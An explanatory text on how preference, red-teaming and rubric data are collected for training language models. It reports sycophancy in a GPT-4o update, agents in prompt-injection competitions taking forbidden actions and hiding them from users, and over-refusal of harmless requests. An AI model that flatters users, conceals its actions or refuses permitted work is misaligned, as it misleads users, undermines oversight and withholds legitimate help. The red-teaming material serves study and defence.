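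Suppose the reward model gives C, B, D and A rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The three pairs with a gap of 1 add 0.31 each to the sum, the two with a gap of 2 add 0.13 each, and the one with a gap of 3 adds 0.05. The average is 0.21. Now suppose the reward model gives A 4 instead of 0 because of its confident tone, even though A wrongly claims that a landlord may always keep the deposit. All three pairs involving A are now in the wrong order, and the average rises to 1.21. Training would then lower A's reward and raise the others.

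The six pairs from a ranking of four answers are not six independent judgments, since each answer appears in three of them. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the particular answers too closely and doing worse on new ones. The researchers fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. This also saved computation, because the model processed each of nine answers once instead of reprocessing them for each of 36 pairs. Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four.

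The resulting models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by contractors whose data OpenAI had held back. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the models could hardly have scored much higher.

Developers who keep the strength of a preference can use it in the loss. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap for Llama 2:

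$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the annotator called the chosen answer significantly better, so the reward model has to separate the two answers' scores further to reach the same loss. Another option is to multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that clear preferences count for more. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA project, a reward model trained this way scored 92.7 on a standard reward-model test, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary loss, and it also beat the margin version.

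The strength of a preference matters because it is hard to learn from a comparison between two answers of similar quality. The table gives the percentage of new comparisons in which Meta's reward models gave the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred.

| Strength the annotator recorded | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
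| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |

At the lowest level, the reward models did little better than chance. This supports Meta's later decision to discard such pairs, but discarding them removes a larger share of the data as a model improves. As Llama 2 improved, annotators found more of its answers nearly equal, so each week of work produced fewer clear preferences.

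The two columns come from separate reward models. Meta suspected that it would be hard to train a single model to reward both full answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous ones. It also gave annotators different instructions for the two kinds of comparison.

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the main model on comparisons directly. They began with the usual objective of reward minus a penalty for drift. For any reward $r$, a known formula gives the model that does best on this objective:

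$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference copy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

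The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Let $d(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference copy. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$ Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose training has doubled the probability of answer C and halved that of A. The difference is then $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14$, which corresponds to C winning only 53 percent of the time. A gap of 1 requires the ratio between the two probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities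 of its tokens, and a change of about 5 percent in each of 200 tokens is enough.

Training takes larger steps on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

Because the method's loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the two responses change relative to each other, it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Pairs of nearly identical responses are especially risky. CH-Wang and colleagues found that training with this loss sometimes broke down on pairs that differed by one edit.

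In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better. Later evidence is mixed. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, while Wang and colleagues chose a form of reinforcement learning because it had worked substantially better with similar data in NVIDIA's previous project. Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model can also use responses that no annotator has compared.

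### What a good comparison takes: the HelpSteer3 collection

Most companies keep their preference data and instructions private. HelpSteer3-Preference, part of NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, is an exception. It contains 40,476 comparisons made by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from people's real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models wrote the answers. Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data.

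| Part of the collection | Comparisons | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Thirteen languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | A relevant degree |

Under the guidelines, annotators weigh an answer's overall helpfulness first, then its correctness and completeness, and then its clarity. Length and difficulty of language should normally matter only when answers are otherwise equal. If two answers seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one.

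Annotators also had to judge how serious errors were rather than count them. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The first answer should rank higher despite its two mistakes, because the user asked who won.

To apply these rules, annotators had to read both answers to the end and check the important claims. They could use a search engine for this but not a language model. They also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, where a mistake could have serious consequences, so the question about the tenant's deposit would have been left out of the dataset.

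Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA dropped the pair if any of them rejected both answers. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three judgments that were closest together, or dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This gives cleaner data, but it also removes many of the cases in which people really disagree.

The choice of vendor may also have affected the data. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the English and code parts, most often called one answer "better". Annotators at the translation company Translated, who handled the other languages, more often chose "slightly better", so their average ratings were close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, but the prompts in the other languages may also have been easier and the answers more alike.

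Reward models trained on the collection scored about ten points higher than earlier ones on two tests of whether they could pick the correct answer. The coding data shows how closely a reward model follows the instructions given to annotators. NVIDIA told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their choices picked the correct program in just 54.8 percent of coding pairs on one of the tests, which counted only correctness. The annotators may still have done good work, since they were judging more than correctness.

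### Why the data go stale

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. As the main model improves, it writes different answers, and the reward model has to score kinds of text that no annotator has judged. Meta's researchers warn that the reward model's accuracy can then drop quickly. They therefore collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using the latest versions of Llama 2 to write the answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic likewise updated both its reward model and its main model about once a week with new human data.

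This puts buyers of preference data under time pressure. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks sorting out the instructions, and the buyer often throws away much of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

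If the model isn't improving by then, the annotators keep comparing answers from a version the team no longer trusts. The work is hard to delay, because vendors book people weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming. Buyers also need their training software ready before the first batch arrives, since data they can't use immediately may be out of date by the time they can. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

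Old comparisons keep some of their value. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward models on all the comparisons it had but used only the latest batches for DPO. A plausible reason is that a reward model can still learn what people like from older answers, whereas DPO changes the probabilities of the recorded answers themselves, which achieves little if the model would never write them. Song describes methods that reduce this problem by giving less weight to answers the current model is unlikely to produce.

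Meta also mixed public comparisons of other models' answers into its Llama 2 training data and saw no harm from them. But when one version of Llama 2 learned only from the best answers of the version just before it, it got worse at writing rhyming poems. The problem eased after Meta included the best answers from all earlier versions.

### Length, opening words and flattery

In the English and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, the preferred answers were 9 to 19 percent longer than the rejected ones, even though length should rarely matter under the guidelines. They also had more headings, bold text and lists. Some of this is probably justified, since a more complete answer often needs more words. But the reward model can't distinguish the words that led to the preference from the rest, so it can learn to reward length itself.

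NVIDIA's results suggest that this happened. Its English reward model scored a short correct answer higher than a short wrong one 84.6 percent of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the figure fell to 59.8 percent. For the reward model trained on other languages, where preferred answers were only 4 percent longer, it fell from 84.7 to 78.3 percent.

Reinforcement learning then increased the difference. After training with the English reward model, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote answers more than three times as long, with the average on one test growing from about 3,800 characters to more than 13,100. When asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, the model now also explained the notation, listed software and gave some advice on composing. Training with the other reward model hardly changed the length of its answers.

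Wang and colleagues partly defend the longer answers, arguing that beginners may find the extra material useful and that other readers can skip it. The model trained with the English reward model also improved from 62.4 to 87.0 on a set of difficult user questions, while the other version reached only 69.8. But language models grade that test, and Song's survey lists a preference for long answers among their known biases, so part of the gain may come from that bias.

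Annotators can also give too much weight to the opening words of an answer. Lambert calls this prefix bias and says it can easily pass from the data into the finished model. An annotator with seven minutes of reading to do may form an opinion in the first few lines. They could then prefer an answer with a firm opening, such as "Yes, your landlord must return the deposit", even if the conditions that follow contradict it.

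Flattery is harder to write a rule against, because annotators may not notice that it affects them. The risk is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the answer, as in Meta's procedure, since an answer can then flatter that person's own views. Lambert mentions the idea of giving the two tasks to different people. That would make long conversations impractical, because the prompt writer would have to wait for the other person to choose an answer before writing the next prompt.

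OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

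The episode suggests that asking more users may not reveal flattery. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, in a kind of test that looks at votes, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The episode does not isolate the effect of human preferences, because votes are not rankings and OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

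### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

Random mistakes do less damage than a shared bias. Suppose people would choose C over D 88 percent of the time, which is a reward gap of 2, and a careless annotator flips a fifth of the labels at random. C then wins $0.8 \times 88 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 73$ percent of the time, which is a gap of about 1. C is still ahead, and more data will make the order more certain. But if annotators share a bias towards long answers, more data of the same kind will only reinforce that bias in the reward model.

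Developers can correct for random flips if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss for a known error rate $\epsilon$:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,L_{\text{recorded}} - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,L_{\text{swapped}}$$

Here $L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the annotator's recorded order, and $L_{\text{swapped}}$ is the loss with the two answers swapped. With an error rate of 20 percent, the recorded order gets a weight of 1.33 and the reverse order a weight of −0.33. The weighted sum, averaged over many random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. At 50 percent, both denominators are zero and the labels contain no information. According to the book, most real error rates are between 5 and 20 percent.

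In the experiments of *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO without such a correction got worse quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while several corrected losses held up better. The paper's own method estimates the chance of a flip from features of each pair, such as length, rather than assuming that mistakes are random. This is more realistic, because people are more likely to err when two answers are nearly equal or when the worse one looks more impressive. The method maintained its performance both on clean data and as flips became more common.

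Finding the individual mistakes is harder. The method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates, during training, how likely each label is to be wrong. When the researchers flipped 20 percent of the labels, the method gave the flipped pairs an average probability of 0.47 and the others 0.20. In a random pairing of a flipped pair with an untouched one, the flipped pair had the higher estimate about 73 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but a project manager who used it to decide which annotators to dismiss would make many mistakes.

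The same paper found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the unaltered labels in a sample of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. GPT-4 supplied those labels, and the reward model could also be wrong, so this figure does not measure human error.

Mislabeling how strongly a person prefers an answer seems to matter less than mislabeling which answer they prefer. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collected judgments about which of two preferences was stronger, then flipped 10 or 30 percent of them. The trained model became worse at estimating strength, but its accuracy at picking the preferred answer barely changed. In one version, accuracy rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting. They tested only a small model with 3 billion parameters.

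## Adversarial prompts: a person tries to make the model fail

Red teaming is the organised search for a model's failures. Annotators who write demonstrations or rank answers look for good answers, but a red teamer succeeds when the model gives a bad one, such as a racist joke, dangerous medical advice or a forged invoice. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to American military exercises in which some soldiers played the enemy to find weak points in their own side's defences.

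### One attack from start to finish

The annotator starts with a harm area, such as housing fraud, and a rule the model should follow. They then talk to the live model and adapt each message to its last reply. In the earlier example, the annotator posing as a landlord brought up the bookkeeping course only because the model had refused to make a fake invoice. Nobody could have written that conversation in advance, since another model might have complied at once or refused both times.

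Afterwards, the annotator records whether the model broke the rule and how serious the result was. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities to draw out chatbots' prejudices against people like them. For each attempt, participants saved the whole conversation, rated the harm, explained the rating and marked the decisive passages. They could also label a case as too ambiguous to judge. Their 82 attempts took about seven turns on average, and the longest took 26.

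Someone other than the attacker should then judge the conversation. The attacker has worked hard to make the model fail and may earn more for succeeding, so they can easily see a borderline case as a failure.

### Anthropic's collection of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the early harmlessness project in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. Seeing two replies gave the workers twice as many chances to find a failure. The company hired 324 people in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on its models. Workers wrote a short plan before each conversation and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 afterwards.

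About 50 people produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Some workers reused one sentence many times, changing only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues blame the pay, because most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations and so could earn more by working faster. The workers also missed some kinds of attack. For example, nobody tried to make the models write a harmful program, even though the models had been trained on computer code.

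Anthropic then asked three reviewers to judge each of 1,000 conversations. The attackers and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.32 for the five-point ratings and 0.49 after the researchers reduced these to yes or no. Among the reviewers alone, yes/no agreement was 0.55.

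Some of the disagreement was deliberate, because Anthropic let the workers define "harmful" themselves. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this approach, which captures a range of opinions, with giving everyone detailed guidelines for applying one definition. An open definition suits a study of what people find harmful, but detailed guidelines are better for a developer who needs to know whether a model broke a particular rule.

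Ganguli and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether a model's instructions for making a weapon or a drug would work, a problem that clearer guidelines would not have solved. A reviewer without expertise in the subject can see whether the model gave instructions, but not how dangerous they are.

### Steering people towards the gaps

When people choose their own targets, many choose the same ones. *STAR*, a method from Google DeepMind (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), used software to write a different assignment for each conversation. Each assignment gave the annotator a rule to break, a level of aggressiveness and a situation to imitate, such as a search for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also named a demographic group. The annotator chose the exact topic. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

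The researchers sorted samples from several collections into 20 themes to see which had received the most effort. The table gives the share of each sample in five of those themes. The last column covers conversations in which ordinary users reported a problem.

| Theme | Anthropic, 2022 | STAR | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 25% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 14% | 4% |
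| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The assignments clearly moved people towards the areas Google had chosen, but they did not bring the attacks much closer to the problems users reported, many of which concerned everyday advice. A developer therefore needs to choose the assignments well, and users' complaints are one source of ideas.

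More detailed assignments require many more conversations, because a developer who wants to compare every combination of race and gender needs enough of them for each one. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that tight instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

STAR treated disagreement as useful information. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate verdict. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and members of a demographic group normally judged attacks aimed at that group. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, and outsiders in 41 percent. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

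### What the attacker needs to be good at

Polished writing matters less for adversarial prompts than for demonstrations, and the prompts in the Korean study averaged only 17 words. Persistence matters more, because most participants failed at first and improved quickly after their first success. They also had to be inventive to find a new approach after each refusal.

Successful attackers need what *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls an "antagonistic imagination". A tenancy lawyer who writes excellent answers about deposits may never wonder how a dishonest landlord would use the model, while a former letting agent with no legal training might immediately think of ways to misuse it.

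Knowledge of a subject or community helps too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that instructions for human red teamers often specify the expertise they need, from highly specialised degrees to experience of red teaming. Kim's participants based attacks on discrimination they had experienced or feared, but the study had no outsiders for comparison. In STAR, members of a group were not significantly better than outsiders at making the model fail when the attack concerned that group. This evidence suggests that personal experience matters more for judging a response than for provoking it.

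### Public competitions

Companies can also find skilled attackers by offering prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran two large competitions in 2025 in which people attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which focused on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working.

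| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks kept as a test | 4,700 | 2,679 |

Each scenario gave the attacker a precise goal, which made judging easier than in Anthropic's project. In the first competition, automated judges gave the initial verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. In most scenarios of the second, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an LLM judge checked whether its final reply hid this from the user.

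Dziemian and colleagues note that, even with prizes, a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They removed exact duplicates of attacks, but their method would miss copies that differed by a single character.

### What the success rate leaves out

The usual measure of red teaming is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts judged successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

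Suppose two annotators each submit 100 prompts. The first makes the model fail 60 times, always with the same method on the same topic, while the second makes it fail 25 times across ten topics. The first has a higher success rate, but the second has found problems on more topics. The developer may be able to make one change that fixes all 60 failures found by the first annotator.

A project manager therefore also needs to track coverage, the share of planned areas that annotators have tested properly, and novelty, whether a failure differs from those already recorded. A few unsuccessful attempts to make the model fail in an area do not prove that the area is safe. If a model fails 10 percent of the time on some topic, there is about a 35 percent chance ($0.9^{10}$) that ten independent attempts will all miss the problem.

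The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the second competition, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Some researchers count a scenario as broken if any of many attempts works. If each attempt independently has a 3 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 26 percent after ten attempts and 95 percent after 100.

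The choice of judge can also change the measured attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 responses from two models to eight automated judges. For a single model, the success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent depending on the judge. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama 3 under one judge and less vulnerable under another, while a human annotator found little difference.

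Some of these judges measured different things. The simplest checked only for refusal phrases, so when a prompt asked for fake news, it counted an obvious joke as a successful attack. Another flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Even with a single judge, the threshold changed the result. Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6 percent when they counted scores of 3 or higher out of 5, and 1.3 percent when they counted only scores of 5.

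The human labels came from one person, who could not check everything either. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country. They reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that published success rates often do not support claims about which system is safer.

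### Turning attacks into training data and tests

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can use an attack only if it is paired with a better response. For the landlord's last message, that response might explain what a cleaning invoice normally contains but decline to write a backdated one addressed to a real tenant. Anthropic used its workers' choices between replies to train a reward model for harmlessness.

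Developers can also train a separate filter on harmful and harmless conversations to block dangerous requests or answers. For reinforcement learning, the adversarial prompt alone may be enough if an automated judge can score each new response.

Developers keep other attacks as tests, and these must stay out of training. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers ranked one set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is a harder test than a random split.

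A fixed test soon stops being useful. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the set from the late 2025 competition, apart from one case that the automated judge had misjudged. The set can therefore no longer distinguish GPT-5.6 from a more robust model. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions every quarter for this reason.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. In Anthropic's 2022 tests, the models that were hardest to attack generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful ones, but Ganguli and colleagues thought these models were often safe only because they were evasive.

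Models can learn to refuse a request because of a word in it rather than its meaning, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. If developers train a model to refuse the landlord's request for a fake invoice, it might also refuse a tenant who asks how to recognise one.

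To prevent this, developers add harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. These prompts have to resemble the attacks closely. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers found the phrases in harmful training prompts that triggered refusals and used them to generate 248 harmless prompts. These gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than about 22,000 ordinary instructions.

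*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 18 types of harmless prompt that look harmful, including words with two meanings, violent fiction, historical discussion and professional questions. A language model generates the prompts, and a classifier removes any that are harmful. The method then drops every prompt that the model being trained fails to answer suitably and helpfully.

This last step may discard some of the most useful examples. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar procedure that generated four answers to each harmless prompt and kept the prompt if at least one answer was not a refusal. The model refused 17.5 percent of the time, and 91 percent of the prompts were kept. If it had refused every prompt equally often, about 99.9 percent would have been kept. The model must therefore have refused some prompts almost every time, and those are the prompts it most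 needs training on. Having people write the missing answers would be a good use of a small budget for demonstrations.

Safety tests should also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes existing collections of these prompts, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, that developers can use to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. A lower attack success rate is an improvement only if this refusal rate has not risen much.

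### Human and automated attackers

Language models can now do much of the attacking themselves. OpenAI built GPT-Red by training an attacker model against several defender models at once. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new weaknesses.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the late 2025 competition, replacing the human attacks with new ones. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human attackers when it couldn't test its attacks on the target first, and better when it could. GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the people. Older results were more mixed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, but people sometimes did better when a challenge needed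 creative reasoning.

The OpenAI comparison covers only part of a red teamer's job, because people had already designed the scenarios and decided what would count as harm. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

Automated attackers can also become repetitive, because training rewards them for whatever works. OpenAI's attacker often settled on a narrow range of methods when trained against a single model, so the company added more defenders. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training raised the success rate on new goals from about 21 to 38 percent, but the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average. A reward for variety helped in some runs and ruined others. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the variety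 of attacks alongside their success rate.

Machines can produce successful attacks for much less money than people can. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) puts the cost at no more than $0.10 per successful attack on an AI agent. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000 in 2022, or more than $4 for each attack the workers considered successful. The prize money in the late 2025 competition came to about $4.60 per success. These projects attacked different systems and the figures exclude engineering costs, but the gap is wide enough that few developers would now hire people just to produce more attacks of a familiar kind.

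People are more useful than automated attackers for deciding where to look and for judging difficult cases. Developers tend to give automated attackers instructions that describe harm in general terms, while their instructions to people are more often about a specific field. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human red teamers. If machines take over all routine attacks, beginners may have fewer chances to learn the work.

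### What the work does to people

Red teamers see disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also help to create it. Someone testing for racism may have to write as a racist for hours. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even though red teamers know they are talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues also cite research in which the people who were best at the work felt worst about themselves. If so, the few people who produce most of the attacks may also be at the greatest risk of psychological harm.

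Kim and colleagues measured the effects on 20 participants who spent 45 minutes provoking a model into insulting their own group. Participants reported a large increase in distress and felt worse about how others saw their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. Yet 14 wanted more time, and some felt that they were protecting others, so an annotator's enthusiasm does not prove that the work is harmless.

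Anthropic's reviewers fared better. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. But they were reading attacks and could skip any conversation after a preview, whereas Kim's participants had to provoke prejudice against themselves. Kim's study had no comparison group. It also measured the effects immediately afterwards, so it cannot show how long they last.

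There is little other direct evidence. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who work with potentially harmful content, only nine of whom did any red teaming. Several protections the paper lists from research on moderators, such as blurring images, removing colour and muting sound, do little for someone reading text.

To protect participants, Kim and colleagues turned away applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched participants for distress and let them stop at any time with full pay. Afterwards, they offered a breathing exercise and held a debriefing. Distress still rose, though it might have risen more without the screening and monitoring. The researchers measured distress before the breathing exercise and debriefing, so the study cannot show whether those helped.

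Pendse and colleagues propose further measures, based on how actors, therapists and war photographers cope:

- Red teamers could use a separate account or persona for attacks and have a routine for stepping out of the role.
- Managers could vary the assignments and limit exposure to disturbing material, much as hospitals limit staff's exposure to radiation.
- Companies could employ support staff who know the work, including former red teamers.

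*PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that writing about a character in the third person may also create some emotional distance. These ideas are plausible but still need testing on red teamers. Paying by the hour, as Anthropic did for its reviewers and Google did for STAR, is easier to justify because it removes the pressure to rush through upsetting material and the incentive to submit the same attack repeatedly.

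## Rubric scores: experts write criteria and grade answers against them

Rubric scoring involves two jobs, writing the criteria and grading answers against them. A developer pays for the criteria once per prompt, but every new answer has to be graded, and LLM judges now often do the grading.

An older form of rubric scoring uses the same criteria for every prompt. For NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Using fixed attributes avoids writing criteria for each prompt, but a 2 for correctness doesn't show which fact was wrong, and each annotator has to work out what a correct answer would be. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked less well in training than criteria written for each prompt,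 because it missed what particular questions required.

### From a task to a rubric

Writing criteria can take a lot of work. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test for AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Three experts worked on each prompt. One drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third made an independent final review. They produced 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per prompt. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt, although the total may include some grading.

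The writers of another test, for questions about law and finance, followed five rules. As Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) explain in *PRBench*, these were:

- Each criterion must be correct and precise.
- Criteria must not overlap, but together they should cover everything a perfect answer needs.
- Each criterion tests one thing.
- Most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it.
- It contains all the information a grader needs. "Gives the correct deadline" would fail this rule, because the grader would have to look the deadline up.

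The writers then weighted each criterion. They placed it on one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before choosing a number within that level's range. This makes the weights more consistent, because people find it easier to judge whether a point is essential than whether it deserves 7 or 8.

Trial grading shows where a rubric goes wrong. Suppose the lawyer who wrote the earlier rubric for the tenant's question tries it on a dozen answers. An answer that explains ordinary wear but ignores local rules gets the same score as one that covers local rules but ignores wear. The lawyer thinks the first is much better and raises the criterion about wear from three points to five. Two graders also disagree about whether an answer invented a legal deadline, because neither knows the real ones. The lawyer changes that criterion to "states a deadline without knowing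 where the tenant lives", which anyone can check.

### The scoring formula

The usual score is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, divided by the positive points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, m_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The table applies the lawyer's revised rubric to one answer.

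| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates damage from ordinary wear | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Says that the rules depend on where the tenant lives | +3 | No | 0 |
| Tells the tenant to ask in writing for an itemised list | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| States a deadline without knowing where the tenant lives | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The answer gets 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of 10, a score of 0.3. Without the deadline, it would have scored 0.7. For a criterion with negative points, "met" means the answer has the fault, which is easy to get backwards.

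A score can fall below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a clinician whose patient has haemophilia, a bleeding joint and falling blood pressure. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The answer they graded mentioned fluids but gave no dose and no instruction to call for help, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25. Omitting the instruction lowered the score by 20 points, because the answer missed the reward and incurred the penalty. PRBench's rule against overlap would forbid counting one omission twice, though a doctor might want that for an emergency.

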